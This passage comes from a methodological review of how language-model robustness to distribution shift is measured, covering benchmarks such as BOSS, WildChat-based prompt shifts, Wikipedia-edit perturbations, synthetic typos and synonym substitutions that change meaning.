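The choice of original test can also determine which model looks more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models had higher effective robustness when ImageNet was the original test, but the ranking reversed when the original test was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on an original test that doesn't match its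 training data, which lowers its expected score on the shifted test and makes its actual score look better by comparison.

Shi and colleagues correct for this by using an original test for each kind of training data and predicting accuracy on the shifted test from both scores, which means fitting a plane instead of a line. In another comparison, this reduced the measured effective robustness of ImageNet models on a shifted test from 3.9 points to 0.6. The same problem may have made the models that Awadalla and colleagues tested without fine-tuning look more robust than they were, since SQuAD was not their training data.

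### Choosing harder shifts

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that many earlier tests had used shifts that were too easy. Researchers had often trained a model on one collection of film reviews and tested it on another. Others chose collections because they were popular. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model on Amazon reviews, it scored 91% on further Amazon reviews and 93% on film reviews from IMDb. (IMDb has no neutral reviews, which may have made it easier.)

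Their own benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one large, varied collection of texts for training and three for testing. To choose the test collections, they used SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged the lists over each collection and scored how closely the averages pointed in the same direction, with 100 meaning identical. They discarded collections too close to the training data, allowed one per source, and preferred those on which the trained model's score dropped most. For judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, the candidates compared with Amazon, the training collection, as follows.

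| Collection | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy (%) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC, product reviews | 86 | 95.6 | No |
| DynaSent, sentences chosen or written to be hard for models | 57 | 47.4 | Yes |
| Yelp, customer reviews | 49 | 89.3 | No |
| IMDb, film reviews | 37 | 92.7 | No |
| SST, sentences from film reviews | 34 | 75.2 | Yes |
| SemEval, tweets | 25 | 49.9 | Yes |

Similarity to Amazon was a poor guide to difficulty. IMDb is less similar to Amazon than DynaSent is, but the model's accuracy was almost twice as high on IMDb as on DynaSent.

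Choosing collections by how far a model's score drops produces a harder test, but it also favours collections with careless labels, unclear texts or a different labelling standard, because these lower the score too. People's scores on the same collections would help to tell a hard shift from a badly labelled one. Several BOSS collections also aren't natural text. An automatic attack produced one of the collections of abusive comments, and the language model GPT-3 wrote another. An average score on BOSS therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

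Yuan and colleagues also found that scores on the original and shifted tests do not always follow the straight line used to calculate effective robustness. When they varied the models' size and training, the two scores usually rose together. For questions written to fool models, the shifted scores rose slowly at first and then quickly as the original scores improved. On some tests of whether one sentence follows from another, they fell first and then rose. Fitting a straight line to such data would give misleading values of ρ.

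### Real prompts from other users

All of these collections have fixed answers. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied open-ended requests to chatbots with a method they call LENS. Their data came from WildChat, about a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. They kept about 479,000 English conversations and used only the opening prompt and reply from each. They then split the prompts in three ways:

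- **Time:** They sorted the prompts by date and cut them into 12 equal parts, which they call months. A model trained on prompts up to one month then answered prompts from a later month (64 settings).
- **User group:** Treating each internet address as one person, they formed eight groups by how early people started using the service and how many prompts a day they sent. A model trained on one group answered another group's prompts (56 settings).
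- **Place:** They did the same for nine places, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo (72 settings).

These 192 settings required 27 training sets. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned the base models Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set, producing 81 models. They trained the models on prompts and the replies that OpenAI's models had given.

In each setting, the model trained elsewhere was compared with a local model (an "oracle" in the paper). The local model had the same base and was trained on the same amount of data, drawn from the month, group or place being tested but excluding the test prompts. GPT-4o compared the two models' replies to 100 prompts and picked the better one or declared a tie. With three base models, this gave 57,600 comparisons. The last column below shows what the loss rate would be if the two models were equally good and each won half of the comparisons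 that weren't ties.

| Split | Lost (%) | Won (%) | Tied (%) | Loss rate if equal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44 | 37 | 16 | 41 |
| User group | 87 | 2 | 9 | 45 |
| Place | 88 | 1 | 9 | 45 |

The average loss rate over all settings was 73%, and the paper's text gives 88% for user groups. Seegmiller and Preum describe these results as large performance drops, but a loss rate measures how often the judge preferred the local model's replies, not how far accuracy fell. A model could give correct and useful replies and still lose every comparison, if the judge found the local model's replies slightly better each time. Even a perfect copy of the local model would lose about half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie.

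On this reading, time has a modest effect. The model trained on older prompts lost 54% of the decided comparisons, although its losses grew with the gap between training and testing. The local model here was trained on all months up to the test month, so the two models' training data came partly from the same period. In the other splits, the training data came from entirely different groups or places. The table therefore doesn't show that time matters less than who the users are.

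Between user groups, the outside model lost 98% of the decided comparisons. This can't be because some training sets were better overall, since each pair of groups was compared in both directions and a better set would have won both times. But the local model may have had an advantage from training on other prompts by the same people. Frequent users often sent the same template with small changes. In the published examples, both Pennsylvania prompts are requests for scripts about college sports, and both Massachusetts prompts are requests for vividly detailed stories. If a few frequent users supplied much of the data for a place, the local model may have adapted to them more than to the place. Putting all of each person's prompts in either the training data or the test data would show how much this matters.

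Language may also explain some of the difference between places, since one of the Paris examples is in French despite the restriction to English. Another useful control would be a head-to-head comparison of two models trained on separate random samples of the same prompts. Seegmiller and Preum compared random samples when they measured the distance between collections, but not when they measured loss rates.

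### Measuring the distance between collections

Distance measures need no labels, so a bank could run one on its inbox every week. Seegmiller and Preum used four such measures. MAUVE groups texts by their numerical representations and compares how often texts from each collection fall into each group. Its score is near 1 for similar collections and near 0 for different ones. The Δ-score estimates how well a text from one collection represents the other, and 0.5 means no shift. BLEU counts shared words and short phrases. Perplexity measures how poorly a model trained on one collection predicts the words of the other.

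| Split | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

All three measures in the table showed more shift in the real splits than between random samples. Perplexity stayed closer to its random level, possibly because the base models had been trained on so much text that few prompts were hard for them to predict.

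The distances did not predict the loss rates across splits. User groups were closer together than months by every measure in the table, yet the loss rate between groups was twice as high. Places were much further apart than user groups on MAUVE but had almost the same loss rate. Within a split, distance was more informative. Prompts from California and Tokyo were unusually similar, with a MAUVE score of 0.54. The model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's, compared with the average of 88%. The bank can use changes in such a score to detect that its customers' messages have changed, but it still needs new labels to find out whether the classifier now makes more mistakes.

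### When the training text is unknown

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) defines out-of-distribution data by comparison with the training data. This comparison is easy for a model trained only on SQuAD, but a large language model may have learned from the same newspapers, Reddit posts and product reviews that a tester presents as new.

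Some papers simply assume a shift, as *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) does for both of its benchmarks. A model can then look robust because the benchmark resembles its training text, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Seegmiller and Preum partly avoided this problem by keeping the base model fixed and changing only the fine-tuning data, which they knew. Their claim is therefore about a shift from the fine-tuning prompts, regardless of what the base model had learned before.

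Yuan and colleagues concluded that time is the only confirmed shift for large language models, because a model can't have trained on text written after its developers stopped collecting data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports experiments in which models did better on text from years close to their training data and had more trouble generalizing from past to future than from future to past.

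But the cutoff date may be uncertain. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models check citations, had to infer one model's cutoff from its release date and its predecessor's cutoff. It also notes that Anthropic gives separate dates for the end of a model's training data and the end of its reliable knowledge. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates cutoffs, including those that developers have not announced, by asking models about recent events.

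Even when the date of a text is known, a lower score on newer text may have a cause other than its newness. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), all nine models scored lower on puzzles posted after a set date in 2026 than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 fell from 66.7% to 60.7%, and Grok 4.7 from 56.5% to 32.0%. But the stated training cutoffs of both models extend to June 2026, so the newer puzzles did not come from after their training period. The newer puzzles may be harder, especially for weaker models, and the models with earlier training cutoffs could have lost points for the same reason.

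Whether accuracy declines on newer text can also depend on the form of the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on scientific papers from a 26-month period. Accuracy did not decline after the models' training cutoffs when a language model wrote the questions, but it did decline on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. Steady accuracy on one type of question therefore doesn't prove that a model handles newer material as well as older material.

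Researchers can measure the shift directly if they use models whose training text is public. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, tested eight such models on six collections of questions about Wikipedia passages. They took earlier and later versions of each passage from Wikipedia's edit histories. They measured how similar each version was to the article text in the model's training data, then compared accuracy across ten bands of similarity. They left out questions that a model could answer without the passage.

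Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. For the OLMo models, it fell by an average of about 6.6 points for every 0.1 drop in similarity. The drop was most striking for OLMo-2-7B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy was 71.1% in the most similar band and 12.5% in one of the least similar.

The selection of questions partly explains why the model scored only 12.5% on yes-or-no questions, far below what guessing yes or no would normally give. Wu and colleagues removed every question that the model answered correctly without the passage, so a model that ignored the passage and repeated its first answer would score zero. The model could also reply that a question was unanswerable. The low score is therefore consistent with the model often failing to use an unfamiliar passage, but it doesn't mean the model would get seven out of eight ordinary BoolQ questions wrong.

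The edited passages might also have lost the information needed to answer. For questions whose answer is a phrase from the passage, Wu and colleagues checked that an accepted answer still appeared, but this doesn't guarantee that the passage still supports it. They did not check every yes-or-no question in a comparable way. Their better evidence comes from doctoral students who answered samples from each band in four of the collections without knowing that the passages had been edited. The students' accuracy did not consistently fall as similarity fell. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and repeating the experiment on leading commercial models would require training data that their developers do not publish.

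## Changing existing test items and keeping their old answers

A tester who has no new labelled text can change the items of an existing test and reuse their labels. If a program adds typing errors to the 13,083 queries in BANKING77, the tester gets another 13,083 items for almost nothing, as long as each query still belongs in its old category. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite six benchmarks in 38 varieties of English, which produced about 952,000 items with their original labels. The paper reports about ten hours of computing per dataset. Miller and colleagues, by contrast, had to pay people to write and answer every question in their four new test sets.

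The method also gives the tester more control, because the original and changed messages can differ by only one letter. The tester can also add more typos, going from one in every ten words to four and then seven, and measure how much the score falls. If the old labels are still correct and the drop is too large to be chance, the drop is due to a weakness in the model.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) presents HELM, a benchmark that tests many models on many tasks. The paper gives practical reasons for changing existing test items, a method that requires only the items themselves. Measuring a natural shift would have required texts marked by source or user group, and information about each model's training data. HELM's developers had neither for most of their tasks and models. They ruled out deliberate attacks because an attacker has to query each model many times.

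"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) used only mild changes that occur in real use, such as capitalization and common misspellings. It applied them only to classification, question answering and information retrieval, because it identified no uniform way to say how the right answer should change for long generated texts. It also identified no general procedure for making edits that do change the answer, so it used contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues wrote by hand, which covered only two of HELM's tasks.

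### What a wrong label does to the score

When a tester changes an item to x′, whose correct answer is y′, but keeps the old label y, the first line below gives the measured drop in accuracy. The second line comes from adding and subtracting the true accuracy on the changed items.

measured drop = E[f(x) = y] − E[f(x′) = y]

= ( E[f(x) = y] − E[f(x′) = y′] ) + ( E[f(x′) = y′] − E[f(x′) = y] )

The first bracket is the accuracy the model really lost. The second is zero if every item is valid, and otherwise it can be positive or negative.

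Suppose a classifier sorts 94% of 1,000 bank messages correctly both before and after an edit, but the edit changes the correct queue for 50 of them. The classifier gets about 47 of those 50 right, and a tester who kept the old answers marks all 47 wrong. The tester measures a drop of 4.4 to 4.7 points, depending on how many of the other 3 match the old answers, even though the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed. A classifier that gave the same answers as before the edit would lose no marks, so the error doesn't cancel out when a tester compares two models on the same items.

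HELM's scoring is especially sensitive to invalid versions because it takes a model's worst result over all versions of an item. If each of five changed versions has an independent 2% chance of being invalid, nearly 10% of items will include at least one. Mild changes are therefore a sensible precaution.

### Ways of making the changed text

The table shows a faulty result from each of four common methods. The second example comes from *Trans-EnV*, and the others are invented.

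| Method | Before | After | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | My card is now working. | My card is no working. | The typo makes another word |
| Dialect or learner features | Joe has twice as many cars as Robert. | Joe has twice many car Robert. | The comparison is hard to recover |
| Paraphrase by a language model | The shop declined my card this morning. | My card isn't working. | A detail that decides the queue is gone |
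| Recorded human edits | The museum has 24 rooms. | The museum has 27 rooms. | The editor changed a fact |

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a typo generator for 12 languages. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two adjacent letters. It swaps only letters that a touch typist types with different hands, since such slips tend to happen when the hands move out of sequence. It picks words with probability proportional to the square root of their length, so it picks a nine-letter word 1.5 times as often as a four-letter one. Within a word, it puts typos more often in the middle and at the end.

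MulTypo doesn't change numbers, whether written as digits or words. Zhao and colleagues admit that this makes the typos slightly less realistic, but changing a digit in a maths problem would usually change the answer. The program doesn't protect "now" or "not" in the same way. Its heaviest setting makes seven typos for every ten words, far more than most customers would make, and at that rate people may be unable to work out some words too. In most languages, raters found MulTypo's errors more natural than random ones.

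Lee and colleagues chose 18 dialects from an atlas in which linguists had recorded 235 grammatical features across 77 varieties of English. For learner English, they combined ten native languages with two levels of proficiency. Older systems apply fixed rules, which take a lot of work to write and miss differences in vocabulary. Language models often fail to apply a feature when given only its name. Lee and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write a guideline for each feature, with a test of whether the feature fits the sentence and instructions for applying it. A second model applied the features one after another, and a third checked after each step that the meaning was preserved.

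The checking model accepted the sentence about Joe and Robert after one guideline removed plural endings and another removed prepositions, including both instances of "as". Its instructions were to ignore grammar and missing prepositions, which covered both changes. A real learner may occasionally drop a preposition, but the program removes every one it finds, and few learners would write the resulting sentence. When annotators reviewed the checking model's decisions, its precision was 83.6%, so about one in six of the changes it accepted had altered the meaning.

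Scores on the learner versions of WinoGrande also suggest that some items are broken. Each question offers two choices, so a model that merely found the English difficult should still get about half right by guessing. All seven models averaged below 50% on learner English, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from 91.1% to 44.6%. The models may have answered "none of the above", which the prompt allowed and which would be reasonable if a sentence no longer contained the information needed.

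The learner versions also leave out questions whose vocabulary the program could not simplify enough. At the lower proficiency level, only 7,246 of the 14,042 exam questions in MMLU remained. The paper compares scores on these subsets with a single score for each full benchmark, so the two scores in each comparison come from different sets of questions.

A language model can make more kinds of mistakes when it paraphrases freely, because no guideline limits what it may change. It can replace a specific complaint with a general one, as in the table, and the loss is easy to miss because the result reads smoothly. Terragni's group found paraphrases that changed the meaning among its false alarms, and GPT-4's summaries of patients' cases may have dropped clinical facts. The choice of model also matters. When Lee and colleagues had six models follow their guidelines, the smallest kept the meaning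 in 14 of 25 rewrites and the others in 23 or 24. A second model can check the paraphrases, but it may overlook the same details as the first.

Testers can use errors that people have made instead of inventing changes. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected misspellings from French and German Wikipedia edits and from essays by learners of German and Czech. They listed the misspellings of each word, then replaced every listed word in a set of talks with one of its misspellings, chosen at random if there were several. This altered 40% to 51% of the words in the test texts. The individual errors are real, but they did not occur together in the same sentence, and a rare misspelling of a word was as likely to be chosen as a common one.

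### Passages from Wikipedia's edit history

In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) copied whole Wikipedia edits instead of single words. They used nine collections of questions about Wikipedia passages. For each article, they compared every revision with the one before it to find paragraphs that an editor had modified. If the older version of a paragraph matched a test passage, they replaced the passage with the newer version and kept the questions and answers. When a passage had several such edits, they picked one at random.

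They kept an edited passage if it still contained all the accepted answers to at least one question. For a question that the passage can't answer, it had to contain the recorded "plausible answers" instead, which are tempting but wrong. They then scored 42 models on the original and edited passages.

| Questions | Models | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, all edited passages | 16 older models | −0.2% to −1.5% |
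| SQuAD, challenge sets | GPT-4o | −7.8% and −6.2% |
| SQuAD, challenge sets | 25 others | −4.4% to −28.3% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 13 newer models | −3.9% on average |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | The same 13 | −4.7% on average |
| TyDi QA | The same 13 | −8.6% on average |
| Three sets written to defeat models | The same 13 | −11.0% to −12.7% on average |
| DROP (counting, sorting and arithmetic) | The same 13 | −22.2% on average |

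These are relative changes, so a fall from 90% to 70% and one from 30% to 23.3% both count as 22% drops. Weak models can therefore show large relative drops after losing only a few points.

The first row gives the best estimate of how ordinary edits affect SQuAD scores, because nobody selected those passages for their effect on a model. The 16 older models were BERT and its relatives, trained on SQuAD to mark the answer in a passage. Even on answerable questions alone, none lost more than about 3%. Wu and colleagues also tested newer models on the full sets. Most of their scores changed by less than 1.4%, and a few rose.

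In one published example from the challenge sets, an edit does lead newer models to a wrong answer. The question is which Goldman Sachs CEO studied at the University of Chicago, and the answer is Jon Corzine. An editor added many names to the list of alumni, including Jon Winkelreid, a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B then switched their answer to Winkelreid. The edit works like the sentence about Jeff Dean that Jia and Liang added to the Super Bowl paragraph, except that the editor wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

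### Whether the old answers survived the edits

To check the labels, Wu and colleagues took 210 cases from the version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. In each case, at least one older model had been right about the original passage and wrong about the edited one. Two people answered the questions from the edited passages alone, and a third settled disagreements. A case counted as valid if the majority judged that a reader could give the recorded answer, and 86% of the cases were valid. The first two people agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

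So most of the failures were real. The other 14% can't be used to estimate the share of all edited passages with wrong labels, because a wrong label can itself cause a case to be counted as a failure. People might also have got some of these questions wrong on the original passage, which the check didn't measure.

Wu and colleagues also found that the type of edit, such as a correction of style or an added fact, made little difference to whether a model failed, but the location of the edit mattered more. Among answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unedited in 71.5% of the cases where every older model still answered correctly, but in only 34.5% of the failures. Edits to that sentence are the most likely to make a model fail, but also the most likely to change the right answer.

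The automatic filter can't tell these apart, because it only checks whether the words of the answer appear in the passage. Suppose a passage reports that a team won 24 to 21, and the question asks by how many points. The answer is 3. If an editor corrects the score to 27 to 21, the answer becomes 6, but the passage may still contain a "3" in a phrase like "a 3-yard run". The filter then keeps the item with its old answer, and a model that subtracts correctly is marked wrong.

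This is a particular danger for DROP, where many answers are calculated from the passage and need not appear in it. The filter also discards questions whose calculated answer doesn't appear in the passage, so the remaining questions aren't a fair sample of DROP. The validity check covered only SQuAD. The 22% decline may therefore reflect poor arithmetic on unfamiliar text, wrong labels or both. The paper doesn't report how many DROP questions this figure is based on.

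Unanswerable questions have a similar problem. In another published example, the passage describes Jacksonville's urban sprawl after World War II but the question asks about World War I, so the correct response is that the passage doesn't contain the answer. A vandal then changed the number of the war. If an edit like this puts "World War I" in the passage, the question becomes answerable, and the filter will still find the plausible answer "rapid urban sprawl" there.

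### How choosing failures enlarges the drop

The larger SQuAD drops come from two challenge sets, with 234 and 442 questions, which Wu and colleagues built from the older models' failures. They kept only the questions on which at least one older model had gone from right to wrong. If more models failed on the older version of a passage than on the newer one, they treated the newer version as the original, so an edit that had helped the models became one that hurt them.

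For example, the bank classifier from the paired test got 40 messages right only in the original wording and 30 right only in the rewording, so its accuracy over all 1,000 messages fell by one point. If the tester keeps only the 40, accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. If the tester can also choose which version counts as the original, the test can include all 70 messages, and the 30 improvements count as failures. Wu and colleagues made this choice for whole passages and pooled 16 models, so their selection was less extreme, but it worked the same way.

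A newer model that wasn't used to select these items won't fail on all of them, but its drop will still be larger than on a random sample if it shares weaknesses with the older models. Wu and colleagues conclude that it does. Wrong labels would produce the same pattern. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 rewordings are invalid. A good classifier will be marked wrong on nearly all of them, so they make up 1% of the full test but about a quarter of the 40 failures. Any other good classifier will then appear to inherit those errors.

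GPT-4o lost 7.3 points on one challenge set and 5.0 on the other. If about 14% of the challenge questions were invalid, as in the sample of failures, wrong labels alone could account for both drops. But they may not explain the full drops, because the sample was drawn differently and a model can give the recorded answer to an invalid question. Someone would have to check the questions that GPT-4o missed to find out. Until then, the challenge sets are more useful as examples to study than as a measure of how much ordinary edits harm a model.

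### Whether artificial changes can replace natural ones

The most direct comparison is between typos from a program and typos from people, on the same items. Zhao and colleagues inserted three kinds into five tasks in up to four languages and tested one model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. The recorded errors came from WikiTypos, a collection of Wikipedia edits. Two of the tasks gave these scores:

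| Task | Typo rate | Random typos | MulTypo | Recorded edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 10% | 74.8 | 76.6 | 73.1 |
| Questions about a passage | 70% | 56.2 | 61.9 | 52.7 |
| School maths problems | 10% | 46.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| School maths problems | 70% | 12.0 | 38.8 | 16.4 |

In the published scores, MulTypo was milder than the recorded edits from WikiTypos in 13 of 15 comparisons, although the paper's text places its effect between those of random typos and recorded edits. At a 10% typo rate the two were within six points of each other on every task, so MulTypo is a tolerable substitute for recorded edits when errors are light. At 70% on maths problems they were 22 points apart. Part of that gap may come from invalid items, because WikiTypos also includes natural edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, after which the old answer may no longer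 hold.

Belinkov and Bisk tested whether training a model on artificial errors makes it better at handling natural ones, using translation into English. One of their models represents a word by the average of its letters, so scrambling the letters doesn't change the representation. Its scores on scrambled text therefore also show how well it handles clean text. The French results, scored by BLEU against a human translation, were as follows.

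| Trained on | Scrambled text | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 34.3 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 31.9 | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Natural errors | 26.9 | 5.3 | 27.5 |

Training on keyboard typos greatly improved how models handled those typos, but it hardly helped with natural errors. The natural French errors were mostly wrong accents, words that sound alike and wrong verb endings, which a slip of the finger seldom produces. In German, training on keyboard typos lowered the score on natural errors from 9.4 to 4.5. But that model's score on scrambled text also fell, from 27.5 to 10.0, so its training had failed in general and the result is weak evidence about transfer.

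Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reached a different result on the same talks with similar collections of natural errors. During training they left 60% of words clean and dropped, added, replaced or swapped a letter in the rest, using each type of change equally often. On text with as many natural errors as their lists allowed, this training raised the German system's score from 12.5 to 23.3 BLEU, recovering half of the points lost to the errors. The French system recovered 28% and the Czech one about 20%. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point.

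Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the gain to dropped and added letters, which Belinkov and Bisk had not used. When they took dropped letters out of the German mixture, the score fell from 23.3 to 15.0, so the kind of artificial error evidently matters a great deal. The gain was small when errors were rare, at only 0.2 BLEU with natural errors in 2.4% of the German words.

The same training brought no clear benefit on real Reddit posts. Between English and French, scores fell from 21.1 to 20.6 in one direction and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 in the other. Reddit posts differ from the training text mainly in new words, borrowed terms, grammar, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique". Training on random letter changes doesn't prepare a system for those differences, and the posts don't contain especially many misspellings.

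The evidence on images is closer to the Reddit result. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes transferred little to natural shifts, and that only training on more varied data helped with several natural shifts. A new set of photographs differs from an old one in its objects, places and cameras, and adding noise to the old photographs doesn't reproduce those differences.

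In 2025, Wu and colleagues retrained six of the older models on passages altered in 13 artificial ways, such as swapping letters, deleting words or substituting synonyms. This generally helped the models handle the Wikipedia edits, sometimes more than training on real edits did. They contrast this with Belinkov and Bisk's result, though Karpukhin and colleagues had already reported such a benefit for translation in 2019.

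Their evidence is weaker than it appears, because they measured the benefit on the challenge sets, whose questions were chosen partly because the six models had failed on them. A model retrained in any way will make somewhat different mistakes, so it will probably do better on questions chosen for its old mistakes, even if it is no more robust. Retraining the same models on unaltered passages, with a different random starting point, would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

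A model's score can also drop less on edited passages because it started lower on the originals. After training on real edits, DistilBERT, the smallest of the six models, gained 4 points on the edited passages of one challenge set but lost 7 on the originals. RoBERTa lost about 3 points on each.

Artificial typos can therefore represent natural typos reasonably well when they are light and of the right kinds, but not the other ways in which people's messages differ. HELM's developers acknowledge that their test of African American English, which substitutes words in existing items, misses more complex differences between groups because the underlying text still comes from one group. Similarly, a tester who adds "kena" and "lah" to British customers' queries will learn how the classifier handles those two words, but the queries will still be about what British customers ask their banks.

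## Changes that alter the meaning

Even replacing a word with a synonym can change the meaning of a test item. Edmonds and Hirst (2002) write in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice* that words which can replace each other in every context are rare, if they exist at all. Most of the words a thesaurus groups together are near-synonyms. "Lie", "fib" and "untruth" all refer to a false statement, but a lie is a deliberate attempt to deceive, a fib is deliberate but trivial, and someone may tell an untruth out of ignorance. Near-synonyms can also differ in force ("ruin" and "annihilate"), in formality ("drunk" and "inebriated") or in the speaker's attitude ("skinny" and "slender"). Regional words and technical terms come closest to being exact synonyms. "Groundhog" and "woodchuck" name the same animal, but swapping them still changes the style of a sentence.

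Exact paraphrases of whole sentences are rare for the same reason. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, use "quasi-paraphrase" for a sentence with approximately the same meaning as another. In their example, a school says its buses seat 40 students each. Replacing "seat" with "accommodate" gives about as close a paraphrase as possible. "Cram in" adds a criticism and "might accommodate" adds a doubt, but both versions count as quasi-paraphrases.

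Bhagat and Hovy list 25 kinds of change that produce quasi-paraphrases. For each kind, two annotators judged ten pairs of sentences. They accepted 95% of the pairs with approximately equal numbers, 80% of those with a changed modal verb (such as "must" or "might") and 70% of those that replaced an event with its likely result. The percentages are rough because the samples were so small. The paper illustrates these three kinds with the following pairs:

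- "At least 23 U.S. soldiers were killed" and "About 25 U.S. soldiers were killed"
- "Google must buy YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube"
- "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube"

Such pairs may be close enough for a search engine that finds news on the same subject. But if the test question is whether Google has bought YouTube, the second and third changes make the original answer wrong.

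### Kinds of failure

The bank messages in this table are invented, and the other examples come from published studies.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Word sense | I highly recommend it. | I highly urge it. |
| Negation | Pat did not starve. | Pat ate. |
| Quantity | roughly 1.5 percent water | exactly 1.5 percent water |
| Comparison | The fee was less than £2. | The fee was £2. |
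| Technical term | My card payment is still pending. | My card payment still hasn't worked. |
| Deleted function word | How do I top up without a card? | How do I top up a card? |
| Tone | a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride | a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike |

The "recommend" example comes from *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022). WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, lists one sense of "recommend" that means praising something and another that means pushing for it. "Urge" is a synonym only in the second sense. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps that a WordNet-based attack had made in news reports. Of these, 20.2% used a synonym of the right sense and 75.4% used a synonym of a different sense. A program decided which sense each original word had, so its mistakes affect these figures.

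Other programs remove a word and use a language model such as BERT to fill the gap. The replacements fit the sentence but can change its meaning. For example, "good" and "bad" both fit after "The film was". Chiang and Lee found that a list of 30 candidates from BERT contained, on average, 0.08 synonyms that matched the original word's sense and 0.06 antonyms. Nearly all the other candidates were neither synonyms nor antonyms.

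Adding a negation can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when the card that was "now" working became "not" working. Removing a negation by changing the verb is also risky. Replacing "has not eaten" with "has starved" changes the meaning, because somebody who skips dinner has not eaten but has not starved. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a paraphrasing prompt that tells the model to avoid negations. This makes accidental reversals less likely, but if the original question contains "not", the model has to express the same idea without it.

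*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026), the source of the change from "roughly" to "exactly", suggests detecting lost meaning by looking for a situation that the original allows and the new version rules out. For example, a mineral with 1.49% water fits "roughly 1.5 percent" but not "exactly 1.5 percent". If M(x) is the set of situations in which x is true, an exact paraphrase x′ of x needs M(x′) = M(x). Changing "roughly" to "exactly", "some" to "all" or "often" to "always" makes the set smaller. The method doesn't detect changes of tone, since "skinny" and "slender" can be true of the same person.

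Writers of maths tests take particular care with quantities. The paraphrasing prompt in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) requires the model to keep every number, unit and constraint, and a program rejects any paraphrase whose numbers differ from the original's. The program can't catch a change from "at least 5" to "exactly 5", because the number is the same.

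A paraphraser can change the meaning of a text by replacing a technical term with a looser everyday word. BANKING77, for example, has separate categories for pending and declined card payments, so changing "is pending" to "hasn't worked" could make the label wrong, even though a customer may see little difference between the two. Prompts that ask for different wording encourage this mistake, because it is often right to keep the technical term.

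Changing function words, such as prepositions and articles, is riskier than it looks. Bhagat and Hovy found that such changes made up 37% and 30% of all changes in two collections of paraphrases, at least as many as synonym swaps. Most are harmless, and the annotators accepted 85% of them. But a program that deletes short, common words will sometimes delete one that the answer depends on, like "without" in the question about topping up.

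In the "motorbike" example, from Morris and colleagues, an attack replaced three words in a favourable film review, and a reader would now doubt that the critic liked the film. Tone can also change more subtly, as when "good" becomes "tolerable", an example from *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020). *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes prompting a model to rewrite a question in a given tone without changing its meaning or sentiment. These requirements can conflict, because people express sentiment partly through tone.

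### What readers made of altered texts

In several studies, readers judged texts in which attacks had replaced words with supposed synonyms. The classifiers in these studies are old, but the readers' judgements still show how often such replacements change a text's meaning.

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that were supposed to preserve meaning. They asked people to rate their agreement that the meaning was preserved, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the required minimum of 4. Earlier studies had often asked how "similar" the two texts were. Morris and colleagues thought this question was misleading, because readers may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed.

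They then tightened the rules of the better-rated attack, TextFooler. New words and sentences had to score much closer to the originals on measures of similarity, and a grammar checker rejected changes that introduced errors. The success rate is the share of texts for which the attack found a version that changed the classifier's answer.

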